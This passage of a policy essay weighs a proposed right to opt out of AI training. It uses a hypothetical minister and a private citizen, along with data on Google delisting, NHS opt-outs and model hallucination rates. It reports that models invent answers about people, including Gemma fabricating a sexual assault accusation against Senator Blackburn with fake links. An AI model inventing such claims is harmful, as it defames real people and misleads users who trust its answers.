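The real distribution may be even more lopsided. Smith and colleagues found that the frequencies of scholarly concepts fall off faster, in proportion to 1/k^1.23. If mentions of people followed the same pattern, the top 1,000 people would account for about 85% of mentions and the less mentioned half for under 1%.

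### What would disappear with the former minister

Krol is far from the top of any such list, but he is central to one piece of public history. Suppose 1,000 training documents discuss the hospital contract and 900 of them name him. If the developer deletes those 900, the model has a tenth of the material from which to learn which company supplied the equipment and what it cost. If the pattern in BLOOM holds, its accuracy on questions about those facts might fall by about ten points, even though the questions aren't about Krol.

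Parliamentary records present the same choice as the charity run's results. Deleting the record of every vote Krol took part in also removes his colleagues' votes, but if only his vote is deleted from each record, the remaining votes no longer add up to the official result. The table shows the probable effect of each way of honouring his request.

| Question | Delete pages that name him | Mask his name in training | Block answers about him |
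|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract? | Mostly lost | Lost, except for clues such as "the health minister" | Blocked |
| Who supplied the equipment? | Less reliable | Kept | Kept, if the answer needn't name him |
| How did his colleagues vote? | Lost for those votes | Kept | Kept |
| Who was health minister before the current one? | Mostly lost | Lost | Blocked |

Unlearning would be less predictable than any of these, because in tests it has also made models less accurate about related people who had not opted out.

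Models are already weak on contracts and votes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on questions that sources answer differently. Models gave both answers 38.7% of the time for people, organisations and events, but only 12.0% of the time for government and civic affairs. In more than half of the government cases, they gave only one of the answers.

That weakness could help Krol. His name is on nearly every page of the inquiry report, but his old ministry's press releases might say only that "the ministry" had negotiated a good price. An opt-out that removed pages with his name could leave the model with only the ministry's version.

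### Who would opt out

Google's record of delisting requests is the best available guide to how Europeans use a right like this. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counted 1.73 million requests from 2014 to mid-February 2025, covering 6.81 million web addresses. Even if each request came from a different person, under 0.4% of the EU's population would have made one in almost 11 years. Google had removed 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on.

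These totals average about 12,500 requests and 50,000 web addresses a month since 2016, so the 47,000 monthly requests that Staufer cites were probably web addresses.

Private individuals made 90.7% of the requests since January 2016, and another 3.9% concerned minors. Government officials and politicians made 24,034, or about 1.8%. Polskie Radio reports that politicians, companies and public institutions in Poland are using the right more, although private individuals still send over 90% of requests there.

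Much of what people ask Google to remove resembles Maron's address more than Krol's contract. The site with the most removals is mrkoll.se, a Swedish people-search service, where Google approved about three quarters of the URLs submitted. It approved 86% for a French telephone directory, compared with 34% for YouTube. Google also reports refusing a Bulgarian politician's request to hide 11 articles and blog posts about allegedly illegal professional practice, because of the politician's current public role.

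An opt-out from AI training with a simple form would probably attract more people than delisting, which requires a person to find each page and explain what is wrong with it. In England, patients can stop the health service from sharing their confidential records for research and planning. According to reports cited in Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*, more than 107,000 people opted out in May 2021, after a campaign against a new data-sharing scheme, and nearly 1.3 million in June. The June total alone is over 2% of England's population, and roughly one patient in twenty has now opted out.

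Publicity could increase opt-outs. In *GPDOO numbers* (2026), the privacy campaign group medConfidential says 20% of people believe they have already opted out, and it expects an awareness campaign to move the true figure towards 20%. But surveys are an unreliable guide to how many people have opted out. In *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, Understanding Patient Data found that fewer women than men reported opting out, contrary to the official statistics. It also found that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their data said they had opted out, so people may opt out to keep control even if they don't particularly object.

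The group also argues that the health opt-outs did no visible harm to research, because researchers would have complained loudly if they had. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for medical statistics, where one patient's record can often replace another's. In a language model, nobody else's pages can replace Krol's. Even in medical statistics, opt-outs aren't random. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare et al., 2024) describes how they vary with age, sex, region and deprivation.

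The number of people who used Meta's objection form would be a closer comparison, since they objected to AI training itself. But someone who doesn't want Meta to train on their holiday pictures may not mind if a chatbot's answers include where they work.

Based on these figures, the opt-out rate could range from under 1% to perhaps 20%, and about 5% is a reasonable guess for a simple, well-publicised form. The share of prominent people among those who opt out matters more than the overall rate. If 1% of the million people in the earlier example opt out, that is 10,000 people. If 1.8% of those are officials, as at Google, that makes 180. In the worst case, all 180 are among the 1,000 most mentioned people, and the model loses about 10% of mentions instead of 1%. The developer could cut that loss to about half a percent by refusing those 180 requests. Most officials who make requests are probably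 much less famous than the worst case assumes.

### Silence or invention

A gap in a model's knowledge does much less harm if the model answers "I don't know". In early 2025, leading models often made something up instead. OpenAI tests its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and publishes the results in reports called system cards. According to figures that Puneet Anand compiled from those cards, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and invented answers to 19%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and invented answers to 48%. So when GPT-4.5 didn't give the right answer, it made one up about six times out of seven, and o4-mini did so three times out of four.

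OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes hallucination to the way developers score their models. Most tests count only correct answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that declines to answer when unsure. On another set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% and got 24% right, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right. The two models had about the same knowledge, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 75% to 26%.

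By late 2026 the best models had improved a great deal. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current results, 4%. The test covers general knowledge rather than people, so its results aren't directly comparable with PersonQA's, but they show that a developer can train a model to decline most questions it can't answer correctly.

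Nobody has shown that this works as well for people whom a developer has deliberately left out. If a model has learned about nearly every minister in Europe except Krol, it has good reason to treat questions about ministers as ones it can answer. Smith and colleagues found that weak models fill gaps with whatever is most familiar. When they asked one small model for references on political science, eight of the nine it produced were the same famous book with different years of publication. A model without information about Krol might similarly credit his contract to a better-known predecessor, who could then object too.

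Masking every name may avoid this problem, because the model never learns to rely on its memory of people. When Cohen and colleagues let their models search Wikipedia, the masked model gave answers that its search results didn't support 13.2% of the time on one test, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model. These models were small, and a developer would have to give up all recall of names to get this result.

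Models also invent claims about people on whom they have plenty of material. In autumn 2025 someone asked Google's Gemma, a family of small models with published weights, whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports that Gemma described an accusation involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee senate. Blackburn, the lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, first ran for that senate in 1998. She said that the accusation was false and that the links to news articles in Gemma's answer were fake.

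At the start of November, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes the company as saying it had never intended people without a technical background to ask the model factual questions there. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface or run downloaded copies. Three weeks later, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office complained in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that Google had not responded meaningfully to her concerns.

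As in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, an opt-out from training would not have prevented the falsehood about Blackburn, and removing the real articles about her might have made such inventions more likely. She needed a model that declined to answer, or a filter on accusations of serious crimes. Google instead took the whole model off the site, so other users lost more than they would have with either of those measures.

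### Three designs compared

An opt-out could be open only to private people, be open to everyone without conditions, or cover only replicas of a person's face and voice. The first design would allow Maron's requests and still protect Krol's home address, but it would not remove information about Krol's conduct in office. The table compares the three designs. Its estimates of lost mentions assume that 5% of ordinary people opt out and that between 5% and 20% of the 1,000 most mentioned people would do so if they could.

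| | Private people only | Everyone | Replicas only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Little or no loss | Little loss if the developer masks names, possibly more if it deletes pages | No loss in text | Inferred from measurements on small models |
| Mentions lost, out of a million people | 2.4% | 5% to 13% | None | Calculated from assumed rates and Zipf's law |
| Knowledge of public life | Mostly kept | Gaps around whoever asks | Kept | Inferred |
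| Inventions about people | More likely about private people, unless the model declines | More likely about public figures too | No change | Inferred from measured behaviour on existing gaps |
| Protection for Maron's address | Yes | Yes | No | Follows from the design |

The figures for delisting, the surge in health opt-outs, and the effect of removing websites from small models' training data are measurements. The table's estimates for a full-scale opt-out for people are inferred from those figures, because no developer has published a comparison of a large model trained with and without data about people who asked to be excluded.

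A right that covers only replicas would remove the least from what models know, but it does nothing about the facts that worry Maron. Compared with a right for private people, a right for everyone adds little for people like her and could remove several times as much knowledge. On these estimates, the right for private people is clearly the best trade-off of the three, even if uptake reached 20%, which would remove just under 10% of mentions.

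Limiting opt-outs to private people requires someone to decide who counts as private, and the answer changes over time. A student who opts out at 22 may be a health minister at 45. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* explains that the health service keeps a patient's choice on record until the patient changes it, even after death. If AI developers copied that rule, their suppression lists would slowly come to include more politicians who opted out before taking office and more historical figures who opted out while alive. A developer could instead review a request when the person takes public office.

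Restoring the person to the model might be slow, though. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models given further training on new facts learned little or nothing lasting about people and places that had been rare in their original training data. A developer's models could therefore continue to lack information about a minister who had opted out as a student until the developer next trained one from scratch.
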